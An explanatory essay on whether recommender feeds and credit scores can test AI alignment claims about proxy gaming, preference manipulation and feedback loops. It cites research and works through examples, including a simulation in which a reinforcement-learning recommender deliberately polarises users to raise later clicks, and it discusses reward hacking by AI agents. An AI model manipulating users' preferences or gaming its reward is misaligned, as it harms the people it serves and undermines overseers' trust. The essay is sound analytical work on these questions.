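# Whether recommender and credit-scoring systems are valid tests of AI alignment claims

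## Recommenders, credit scores and the three alignment claims

A recommender system is software that picks and orders a few items for a user from a very large stock, such as the videos on a YouTube home page, the posts in a social media feed or the products Amazon shows a shopper. A scoring system is a model that turns a person's record into a number used to make a decision. The best-known example is the credit score, which helps a lender decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Both kinds of system optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people have in mind. For example, a platform may use clicks and minutes spent as a proxy for whether users find the feed worthwhile, and a lender may use missed payments as a proxy for whether someone can afford a loan.

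AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Much of the worry concerns general agents, AI systems that plan and act across many kinds of task (a language model using tools, for instance), and what they would do if they pursued a flawed proxy hard enough. For a long time nobody could check these worries against real agents because hardly any existed. But lenders have used statistical scores since the 1950s and websites have run recommenders since the 1990s, both on very large numbers of people, and the operators hold years of records of what the software put out and what people did next. Vendrov and Nixon argued in 2019 that improving recommenders was itself alignment work. Other researchers treat the same systems as a testbed, studying them to learn about different systems.

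### From a billion items to one feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), a survey by academics and staff of companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, gives a simplified account of the design that most large recommenders share. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then uses quick, rough methods to cut a stock of possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. These methods have to be quick because no single ranking model can evaluate hundreds of millions of items every time somebody opens an app (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026). Ranking scores each remaining candidate. Re-ranking compares the best candidates with one another, so that the user does not get ten posts in a row on one topic.

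The social network X is the easiest case to look into, because it published much of its recommendation code in March 2023 and again in January 2026. In August 2026, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reported, the company added the code that affects how visible a post is. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the 2023 version. It gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and thinned them out with a simple model. A neural network then estimated, for each remaining post, the probability that this user would reply to it, repost it, like it and so on. The score was a weighted sum of those estimates:

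*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that reaction. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The current formula has the same form. X (2026) lists fifteen predicted reactions, including lingering on a post and following its author. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower. A further step lowers the scores of authors who already appear in the feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that the software finally mixes the ranked posts with advertisements.

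Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities in that sum, which are forecasts and can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement. Changing a weight can reorder posts even when the forecasts stay the same. In a made-up example, post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, while post B has 0.5%, 5% and 30%. With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.33 and B about 0.27, so A comes first. If the reply weight falls to 5.0, the value X published in August 2026, and the other two weights stay the same, A drops to 0.16 and B to about 0.23, so B comes first. Real feeds may be less sensitive than this. When Li and Gao put the 2026 weights into their reconstruction of X's ranker, the order of posts hardly changed. Platforms adjust such weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*,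 so published weights may not match those in use later.

The industry calls all these reactions "engagement". Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the company or another party. That correlation is the weak point, and engineers rely on it twice, in the score and in the test they use to decide whether a new model is better than the old one. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for the model that now ranks most of LinkedIn's feed traffic. In an A/B test, where different users get different versions at the same time, the new model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments or reshares by 3.52%. Both are gains in engagement, which don't show whether people were better informed or found better jobs.

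Some platforms also survey their users. Facebook, for example, has asked people whether a post was worth their time. Companies commonly train a model on such answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. Stray and colleagues consider this method promising, but warn that a predicted survey answer is another proxy.

### From a borrower's record to a cutoff

A credit-scoring system has fewer parts. To build one, a lender picks a past date, say January 2024, and pulls each customer's record as it stood that day: missed payments, the share of available credit in use, the age of the oldest account, and recent applications for more credit. Customers who fell seriously behind over the following year or two, often by 90 days or more, get the label "default", and the rest count as good. The lender then fits a statistical model, traditionally logistic regression, to estimate the probability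 of default *p* from the record.

Lenders usually turn that probability into points, with a formula of this shape:

score = *a* + *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

The fraction is the odds of repayment, and the constants set the scale. A common choice adds 20 points whenever the odds double. If 600 points stand for odds of 30 to 1 (a default risk of about 3.2%), then 620 stand for 60 to 1 (about 1.6%).

Lenders use a cutoff to turn the score into a decision. If a good loan earns the lender 5 and a bad one costs it 45, lending is profitable on average when 5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 45 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the loan goes bad. This is true when *p* is below 10%, so the lender approves everyone above the score that corresponds to 10%. In practice, lenders also use the score to set interest rates and credit limits.

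Default is also a proxy, since a borrower who skips meals to pay every instalment on time is recorded as a success. The lender also sees the outcome only for people it lent to, which matters a good deal.

### Learners that look ahead and learners that do not

Whether such a system could come to steer people, rather than just predict their behavior, depends largely on what its training rewards.

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples paired with the right answers, adjusting until its predictions fit. A credit-scoring model learns this way to predict from a person's record whether they will default, and so does the part of X's system that predicts reactions. Training measures only the gap between the prediction and the recorded answer, so it doesn't reward the model if a recommendation today would make the same user easier to predict next month.

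A bandit algorithm chooses an action and observes the reward for that action alone, so it has to use some of its turns to try other actions. The standard version assumes that the algorithm's actions don't affect the state in which later users arrive. Under that assumption, it can't increase its later rewards by changing users.

Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. It works with states, actions, rewards and transitions, and *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) translates these into the terms of a feed. The state is the user together with the user's history on the system. The action is the choice of items, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition is whatever the recommendation does to the state. The learner maximises a sum over time,

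*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. The user is now part of the thing that the learner's actions can alter.

Suppose video A has a 30% chance of a click and doesn't change the user's tastes. Video B has only a 25% chance, but showing it once starts the user on a series, which raises the click rate of the best available recommendation from 30% to 35% on every later visit. A myopic learner, which counts only the immediate reward of each action, shows A. A learner that also counts *T* later visits compares 0.30 + 0.30*T* expected clicks for A with 0.25 + 0.35*T* for B, and prefers B when *T* is 2 or more. A learner's horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards. The arithmetic is the same whether B opens a guitar course or a conspiracy series, so a long horizon doesn't prove harm. Stray and colleagues mention a teaching system in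 which a recommender with reinforcement learning got students to learn faster and finish more courses than a fixed sequence did.

As of 2023, by their account, most recommenders in use were myopic. Reinforcement learning on a feed is hard because the learner usually has to train on logs from an older system, it may have to choose among millions of items, and the items on a screen interfere with one another. Users may also take three to six months to adapt fully to a change, which delays the reward.

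However, repeated retraining can give a recommender a long horizon even when each of its choices looks myopic. A company can train a model to predict something slow, such as a user's total activity over the coming weeks, and show whichever item has the highest prediction. It then deploys the model, collects new data on how people behave under it, retrains, and deploys again. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that, under mild assumptions, each round amounts to an improvement step from reinforcement learning, and the process ends up where reinforcement learning would have. The effective horizon is then the longest one in the metrics. The paper acknowledges that its picture of training is much simpler than real practice, and that the effect of filters and re-ranking still needs study.

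People can also create a feedback loop by retraining and tuning a system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that even with short-term metrics, this outer cycle pushes the system towards whatever long-term strategy makes the company most money. A very small-scale experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives this some support. Ordinary learning algorithms did not use an opportunity to shift their own future data, but adding an outer loop of meta-learning, in which a second algorithm tunes the first by its results, could lead them to use it. A bandit may give up a click now to learn more about users as they are, but of the three methods only reinforcement learning has an objective that can reward changing the user now for a later gain. However, the method alone does not determine how far ahead the whole system,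 including its retraining and tuning, optimises.

### The three claims

The first alignment claim is that optimisers exploit flawed measures. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, and it matters whether the optimiser or someone else does it. Until about 2011 or 2012, YouTube relied mainly on click-through rate, the share of viewers shown a video who click on it. Uploaders, whose work the system was measuring, made misleading thumbnails and titles that did well on this measure, and the ranker, which was the optimiser, promoted them. YouTube then moved to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues describe two circulating explanations for the move, that watch time was a better sign that viewers valued what they saw and that it converted into advertising revenue more directly. These may both be true, and researchers still disagree about whether watch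 time tracks satisfaction or just a different kind of pull on viewers.

A borrower can raise their credit score by paying down a card a few days before the bank reports the balance to a credit bureau (a company that pools such records), then running the balance up again the week after. The borrower's finances are the same as before. Only the borrower is gaming the score, and the model is simply working from a misleading balance. This doesn't closely match the alignment claim, which is about what the optimiser does.

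The second claim is that optimisers learn to change people's preferences. A preference shift is any change in what a user wants that results from exposure to a system, and practically every newspaper, teacher or shop window causes some. Preference manipulation is a shift that the system produces because it raises the system's reward. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that training over a long horizon gives a recommender a direct incentive to manipulate preferences by moving users towards ones that are easier to satisfy. For example, a feed might lead someone with scattered interests to prefer a single genre that it can supply without limit. Some researchers call such behaviour user tampering.

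A credit score alone can do little to manipulate borrowers' preferences, since it does not choose what they see. The nearest case is the software that sets credit limits and sends out offers. Suppose its objective includes interest income over several years, and it keeps raising the limit of a customer who pays off the card every month, until carrying a balance feels normal to that customer. The new habit is a preference shift, but it is manipulation only if the system learned to raise limits because the habit brings in interest, and a rising balance alone does not show that.

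The third claim is that optimisers distort the data they learn from. A feedback loop exists wherever a system's outputs change the data later used to train or judge it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* coined the term in its title for such changes, and notes that they can be harmless or even welcome. In a feed, for example, someone clicks on two football clips, the ranker shows them more football, the next logs contain more football, and the next model gives a higher probability that this person is a football fan. Such loops don't necessarily narrow what each person sees. In the simulated shopping data of *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), most recommenders led individual customers to explore more widely, while customers as a group became less diverse.

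In credit scoring, the feedback loop runs through refusals. An applicant who is refused can't show that they would have repaid, so the lender never learns whether it was wrong. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because outcomes are visible only for the people the system approved. If a score underrates some group and the lender refuses nearly all of its members, there is almost no repayment data with which to correct the next version. Interest rates can instead produce defaults that seem to confirm the score, because a low score brings a higher rate, which makes the instalments harder to meet.

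A loop like that requires no planning, and even a learner that gives no weight to future rewards can sustain it. Preference manipulation, by contrast, requires that the learner, the retraining cycle or the company capture the later payoff.

### Russell's claim

The best-known version of the second claim comes from *Human Compatible* (October 2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell writes that social media algorithms typically maximise click-through, and that they do better by changing what users want, so that their choices are easier to predict, than by simply showing them things they like to click on. Predictable users are easier to supply with items that get clicks, and he says people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm therefore learns to alter its environment, in this case the user's mind,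 to raise its own reward. Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Whether a recommender is rewarded for making users predictable depends on what "maximise click-through" means. If training credits the model with each click separately, the model is myopic and isn't rewarded for making a user predictable later. It is rewarded for this if training adds up clicks over months, or if repeated retraining has the same effect. The passage presents the process as already under way and attributes it to "a few lines of code".

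That part puzzled zdgroff, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI risk. In an April 2021 post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff quoted the passage and asked for evidence, preferably empirical. zdgroff granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could and would do this, but doubted that present ones did. Making people more predictable seemed hard, and any gain from it would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, or from the much larger gain from showing people what they already wanted to click on. zdgroff also set aside similar-looking cases, such as introducing someone to a new channel. This may well lead to more clicks on the channel's later videos, but the person may have wanted that sort of thing all along and only lacked the information.

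The replies did not settle the question. One cited Facebook trials that used deep reinforcement learning to make decisions about notifications, so at least one platform had experimented with the relevant kind of learner. It was unclear whether that learner planned far enough ahead to affect anyone's preferences. Another reply noted that news organisations also change what people want, so an algorithm that sends people to them contributes to the effect without any new mechanism.

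A third reply supposed that extreme political content did not make people's views any more predictable, and asked whether training would then select a model that showed less of it. The writer guessed that it would not, since such content gets clicks in the short term anyway. If that guess is right, Russell's mechanism and ordinary optimization for clicks would both produce a feed full of extreme posts, so counting the posts cannot distinguish between them.

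## What a valid test would require

A study that tests an alignment claim on a recommender or credit-scoring system must measure what the claim is about and be designed to show that the system caused the change. Counting extreme posts is not enough. The result is evidence about general agents only if they share the mechanism that produced it.

### Measure and cause

In psychology, a construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as intelligence or, here, what a user wants. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the scores as measures of that attribute. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which summarises the theory, stresses that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. For example, hours watched can be an excellent guide to how much server capacity YouTube needs but a poor guide to what its viewers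 want.

Hours watched are an incomplete measure of what viewers want, because they don't record whether viewers were glad they watched. They also change for unrelated reasons, such as school holidays. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about both problems, and about outcomes that are easy to score but miss the real question. Research on proxy gaming is especially prone to the last problem, because the data that platforms hold in bulk are the proxies in doubt, and a study that judges a ranker only by engagement can't show that engagement is a bad measure.

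*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several checks of validity that the researchers Jacobs and Wallach proposed, including whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct and whether it predicts related behaviour. Suppose a researcher infers from the logs that a user has come to want more politics. If the inference is right, the user should also say so in a survey and look for politics on other sites, where this recommender has no influence.

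Even people who build recommenders find alignment hard to define and measure. Someone who works on Netflix's recommender, commenting on Vendrov and Nixon's essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, wrote that they didn't know how to measure whether it was aligned with users' interests. They were sure people preferred its picks to random ones, but said that people claim to want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If recommending the documentaries made more people cancel, the commenter was unsure what that would reveal about their true preference.

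Even a good measure of change doesn't show what caused it. If a site has 60 moderates and 40 partisans, and half the moderates get annoyed and leave, the partisan share rises from 40% to 57% although nobody has changed their mind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes changes in who uses a system from changes in what a given user is interested in. Only changes in a user's interests are preference shifts. To tell the two apart, researchers have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, and compare them with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that the company keeps off the system or off a change to it. A holdout can show that the system changed people, but not whether the model learned to change them or engineers picked a design that happened to have that effect.

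### Carrying a result to another system

The claim that recommenders resemble general agents is too vague to test. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) adopts the philosopher Michael Weisberg's idea that researchers validate a hypothesis about a model, of the form "it is similar to its target in respects X, Y and Z". One such hypothesis might be that training rewards both a feed ranker and a chatbot for changes they cause in their users.

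Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal effect measured in one population can be carried over to another. In the simplest case the populations differ only in their mix of groups, and the formula is a weighted average:

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

Here do(*x*) means setting *x* by intervention, *z* is a group such as an age band, and the star marks the new population. Suppose an experiment finds that personalised ranking adds 30 minutes of daily use for people under 25 and 10 minutes for everyone else. In a country where under-25s make up 20% of users, the expected effect is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10, or 14 minutes.

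This works only if the effect within each age group is the same in both places, and researchers can't always tell that from the statistics. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers have recorded language skill, which is only correlated with age. People with the same skill may be of different ages in Los Angeles and New York, so the effects for each skill level may not carry over. Whether to adjust depends on why the cities differ. Researchers can't transfer any findings from one population to another if they have no reason to think the two share any mechanism.

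The third example comes close to proxy gaming. Once doctors establish that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol directly. These products change both cholesterol levels and the original treatment's effect on them, so the old calculation of the treatment's benefit no longer holds without adjustment. A lender faces a similar problem once borrowers learn what raises a credit score.

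Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ, all of which matter when extrapolating from feeds to agents. The distribution of a relevant variable may differ, for instance if a chatbot has more lonely users than a feed does. The strength of an effect may differ, for instance if an hour of conversation moves people more than an hour of scrolling. The causal structure may also differ. For example, language models can learn manipulation by imitating human text, whereas a ranker trained only on clicks can't learn it that way. Reweighting corrects for the first kind of difference but is useless if the others are large.

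To show that agents share the mechanism, researchers may have to learn so much about agents that they no longer need the recommender. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, proposes comparative process tracing as a way to avoid it. Khosrowi illustrates the method with aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to the toxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a known cause. On this account, researchers could compare humans and animals at a late stage that any effect of the toxin had to pass through, so they didn't need to map the whole pathway in humans.

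For preference manipulation, a plausible late stage is when training reinforces behavior that earned reward by changing someone's preferences. A ranker and a chatbot that learned manipulation from reward would both have gone through this stage, and a developer can check for it without first knowing whether the chatbot manipulates anyone.

Khosrowi doubts that the method works as well for prediction. In the aflatoxin case, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans. But statistics on past behavior in a district that has not yet received mosquito nets can't show whether people there will sleep under the nets or fish with them. Most claims about future agents are predictions like this. As a partial remedy, Khosrowi proposes testing parts of the mechanism separately, for instance by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes, and asking people what they would do with a net.

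Direct tests on AI agents avoid having to generalize from one kind of system to another, but their results may not hold in real deployment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 on whether they measured the right property, covered all of it, and would hold up in deployment. None did well on the last criterion. The paper rated reward hacking, the usual name for proxy gaming by an AI agent, "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength of the evidence and not a probability. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could be realistic enough to test the most dangerous properties. This is the best reason to study recommenders and credit scores, whose records come from real use.

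### Two versions of each claim

One commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay objected that the whole problem was political, because the algorithms already maximise engagement, as their creators intended. If so, the company is the optimiser that games the proxy. An organisation-level claim treats the company, its engineers and its model as one optimiser, while a learner-level claim concerns what the trained model itself has learned to do. Claims about proxy gaming also need to distinguish gaming by the people being scored.

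| Claim | Version | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gaming by the optimiser | Organisation-level: the company keeps changes that raise its metric without serving users | Over many launches, changes that raise the metric also raise an independent measure of value to users |
| | Learner-level: the model favours items that score well and serve users badly | Training the model harder on the proxy goes on raising the independent measure |
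| Proxy gaming by the people scored | People who know the rule raise their scores without changing what the score stands for | After the rule becomes public, scores rise and still predict the outcome as well as before |
| Preference manipulation | Organisation-level: testing and retraining favour changes because they shift users' wants profitably | Long holdouts find no difference in what users want, or none that the company gains from |
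| | Learner-level: the model picks items for their effect on what users will want later | A copy trained on simulated users with fixed tastes makes the same choices |
| Distorted data | Organisation-level: retraining on the system's own logs leads its predictions astray | A model trained on randomly gathered data makes the same predictions |
| | Learner-level: the model has learned to act so that its future data are easier to predict | A copy that gains nothing from its later data makes the same choices |

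Evidence for an organisation-level claim doesn't establish the corresponding learner-level claim. If engineers keep whichever of a hundred designs earns most over a year, they may choose one that makes people want more of what the site sells, even though every model inside it is myopic. Data from outside the company will usually fit both claims. The tests in the learner-level rows require a retrained copy of the model or a simulation, and few people outside the company can produce either.

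In the row on people being scored, a rise in scores alone doesn't show gaming. A borrower who permanently pays off a card raises their score and is also a safer customer. Gaming is indicated when borrowers with the same score default more often than they used to. The two kinds of gaming can also overlap. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a system built to anticipate how people will game it has to model how they respond, and may end up manipulating them.

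### Incentives that a learner may never act on

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike) defines three terms for what a learner-level test can find. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to the learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

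They illustrate this with a recommender whose performance depends on predicting clicks. If some types of user are harder to predict than others, driving those users away would improve its accuracy, so it has an incentive to do so. A myopic algorithm that doesn't account for how its choices affect who comes back will not learn to drive them away, and the incentive stays hidden. An outer loop that compares whole training runs does account for this effect and can reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it. The model may be unable to work out which recommendations drive people away, there may be too little data, the result may vary by chance, or the recommender may mostly improve in an easier way, such as by making better predictions.

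So a study that finds no manipulation has tested only the last stage. In the earlier example, video B gets fewer clicks today than video A but starts the user on a series. Even if an audit finds that a ranker always shows A, the incentive to show B is still there, because B would bring more clicks over several visits. To show that the incentive doesn't exist, someone would have to show that the series doesn't raise later clicks.

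A null result is also weak evidence that training did not reveal the incentive, unless the learner would probably have acted on the incentive once it was revealed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a ranker's training reveals the incentive and, if it does, a 20% chance that a ranker of this size detectably acts on it. A test that finds nothing lowers the probability that the incentive was revealed only from 50% to about 44% (0.4/0.9). For a capable learner with a 90% chance of acting on it, the same result would lower the probability to about 9%. For this reason, Krueger and his co-authors built extremely simple test environments, in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any revealed incentive.

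By 2023, several large platforms, including YouTube and Meta, seemed to be considering a move to long-term metrics and stronger reinforcement learning, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A clean audit of a myopic ranker would therefore provide little assurance about its successor. A system can also shift people's preferences without any incentive to do so, so observing a shift doesn't establish that the incentive exists.

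### When influence counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger) identifies four ingredients in earlier definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper doesn't settle on one definition, and each ingredient needs different evidence.

A causal influence diagram is a standard tool for identifying incentives. It maps a system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. The system has an incentive to influence something if a path runs from its action through that thing to its reward. Behavioural data can support two links of such a path by showing that certain items change what users want and that the changed users click more. Whether training credits the earlier choice for the later clicks depends on how the system is trained, which the objective alone may not reveal. A model can also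 learn manipulation from its training data.

Intent is the hardest to establish. Under the paper's definition, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. This excludes accidents. A recommender that tries items at random may happen to show someone the sequence that hooks them, but it would be odd to call that manipulation if it never becomes a pattern. User logs can reveal a pattern but not the process behind it. One proposed test, which requires experimenting on the system itself, is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts in a way that maintains its influence.

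Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Clicks don't show whether users are aware of this. Researchers can ask them, but users may be mistaken about how a feed works, and being asked may prompt them to agree that it changed them.

Showing harm requires comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared otherwise. A randomised holdout is most useful here, because it can estimate the difference the system made. Someone still has to choose the comparison, which could be a chronological feed, random posts, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and judge whether the difference is bad. For example, a news feed that changes its readers' beliefs may be informing them. The paper suggests asking users in advance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how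 they have changed. This bases the judgement on what users say they want, though a company may have reasons not to ask them.

Behavioural data can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about harm and some about incentive. They provide very little about covertness without surveys, or about intent without access to the model. A platform experiment that found a large, profitable shift in users' tastes would be alarming, but it would not show that the system had learned to manipulate them.

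### Vendrov, Nixon and Shah

Vendrov and Nixon wanted people who worry about advanced AI to work on recommenders, mainly because they expected the lessons to apply to advanced AI too. Both kinds of system have to learn human values from limited feedback, communicate with users, and withstand attack (search engines and feeds face attacks from intelligence agencies and marketers every day). Since recommenders already have billions of users, a researcher can try an idea and find out quickly whether it works. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the general alignment problem, but could imagine the figure being 0.1% or 90%.

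They also saw how the plan could backfire. If recommenders came to seem empathetic and trustworthy, people might hand more decisions to AI in general. If the methods then stopped working above some level of capability, overall risk could rise despite real technical progress. In the terms used above, this would be a failure of extrapolation that nobody noticed in time.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disagreed with several steps in the argument. First, he was not convinced that recommenders were doing serious damage. Vendrov and Nixon had written that recommenders were addictive and harmed relationships, cognitive capacity and politics. Shah replied under the essay that two of the four sources were news articles, a third seemed to be about what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth was about phones, where email could just as easily be to blame. Vendrov accepted this.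 The essay was updated on 18 October 2021 to say that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative", but that the main argument didn't strongly depend on it.

That defence seems fair about spillovers, because a method for learning people's values could be useful whether or not today's feeds hurt anyone. It works less well for treating recommenders as a test of alignment claims, because if nobody can show that feeds harm their users, feeds are not yet an example of optimisation going wrong.

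Shah next objected that anyone who cares about alignment should work on it directly. He also expected few spillovers, because he saw the core of alignment as AI systems acting deliberately and making plans in situations their designers haven't seen before, which recommenders don't do. Vendrov called this the real crux. He replied that a small but growing fraction of recommenders are trained with reinforcement learning, and that these can carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. They also meet new situations all the time, he said, because the world around them keeps changing.

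Shah asked how he knew. Most of the reinforcement learning Shah knew of looked to him more like repeating what had worked before than planning. The possible exceptions he named were AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, all very large game-playing projects. The thread contains no experiment supporting either view, but the two views predict different results. Given a kind of user or item missing from its logs, a recommender that plans should find a sequence of recommendations that leads to reward later, while one that repeats past successes should fall back on its usual recommendations or do badly.

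Shah's premise matters little for clickbait or feedback loops, which need no planning. Learner-level preference manipulation over many steps is closer to what he had in mind, although a system could do even that without planning, by repeating a sequence that happened to work on earlier users. If he is right, it would be hardest to use recommenders to test the version in which a system works out a new way to change people that its training never rewarded.

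## What formal models and simulations predict

Shah and Vendrov could not settle whether recommenders plan, because neither had an experiment to cite. Several research groups have since run experiments on simulated people, whose tastes an experimenter can measure exactly. In most of these experiments, an ordinary learning algorithm changed the simulated people's tastes once it had a way to influence them, and it often changed them more when it could gain from doing so later. How far these results apply to real feeds depends largely on how strongly the algorithm can influence tastes, which the experimenters had to assume.

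### From a post to an opinion to a click

Before simulating anything, researchers can use a causal influence diagram to ask whether a system would gain from changing its users. The diagram shows decisions as squares, facts about the world as circles and rewards as diamonds. An arrow pointing to a decision shows what the system knows when it decides, and any other arrow shows that one thing affects another.

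Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, drew such a diagram for a feed that earns its reward from clicks. One arrow runs directly from the choice of posts to clicks, because people click on posts they like. A longer path runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and from those opinions to clicks. To isolate the path through opinion, they imagine a user who sees the feed's usual post but holds the opinion that some other post *d* would have produced. The feed has an instrumental control incentive over opinion if, for every optimal way of choosing posts,

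E[*U*(*O*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*]

Here *U* is the number of clicks, *O*(*d*) is the opinion the user would hold after seeing *d*, and E is the average. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the feed's usual sports clips but would click on 35% of them after reading an angry political post. Showing the post then increases clicks on the sports clips, in addition to any clicks the post itself gets.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram permits such an incentive if and only if it contains a path of this kind. A diagram permits an incentive if the incentive would exist for at least one choice of numbers behind the arrows. The diagram is the same whether the political post raises later clicks by five percentage points or by a thousandth of one, so the method can't compare the strength of different incentives.

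They also suggested removing the incentive by rewarding the feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, rather than for real clicks. Changing those tastes would then not increase the feed's reward. To make the model predict what the original user would do, they proposed training it on how many clicks each post gets when offered on its own.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) shows how a diagram of a recommender can omit an incentive that the system has. Companies usually train click models on logs of people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. The predicted clicks then depend on how people react to being influenced, so a feed trained to maximise them will still adapt to those reactions. A diagram that shows no such incentive could therefore describe both a safe system and an unsafe one. The paper concludes that researchers can rely on the diagrams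 only if the rules governing everything except the decisions are independent of one another. This weakens claims that a system has no incentive more than claims that it has one, since the diagrams in the paper's examples omitted incentives that were there.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply these diagrams to feeds that learn by reinforcement learning. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about university politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. Because the records don't capture this difference, Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable, θ, for the user's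 real interests. Recommendations can change θ, and θ affects later clicks, so the diagram contains the path that creates an incentive.

They call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests, θ, at some point, meaning that it can affect them and would gain reward by doing so. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. Learnability is necessary for exploitation but doesn't guarantee it.

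The second definition is effectively the test suggested earlier for learner-level manipulation, which compares the recommender with a copy trained on users whose tastes are fixed. But it may be too broad. A recommender could learn that people's tastes have shifted after certain posts and adjust its later choices, without showing those posts in order to cause the shift. Its choices would still differ from the copy's, so they would count as exploitation under this definition. A difference between the two is therefore weaker evidence of manipulation than a match is evidence against it.

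Their simulation has three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing, and the recommender picks one of them for each of 30 recommendations. There are five types of user, described by their starting chances of clicking on each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
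| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, Kasirzadeh and Evans's model multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by a random "polarisation factor" that averages more than 1. Right-wing users respond to left-wing items in the same way, but no items polarise centrist users. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped click probabilities at 0.75 (their appendix says 1.0) because they thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on everything from their own side.

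The recommender learned through Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. With a left-wing user, it showed centrist and left-wing items for roughly the first quarter of the session, which let it identify the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing items, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly showed centrists what they already liked.

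The same three phases appeared with four types of user that were missing from training, such as one with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 0.05 chance of clicking on the others. This modestly supports Vendrov's view that recommenders can handle new situations. The recommender's only inputs are how many items it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked, so an unfamiliar user can produce records much like a familiar one's.

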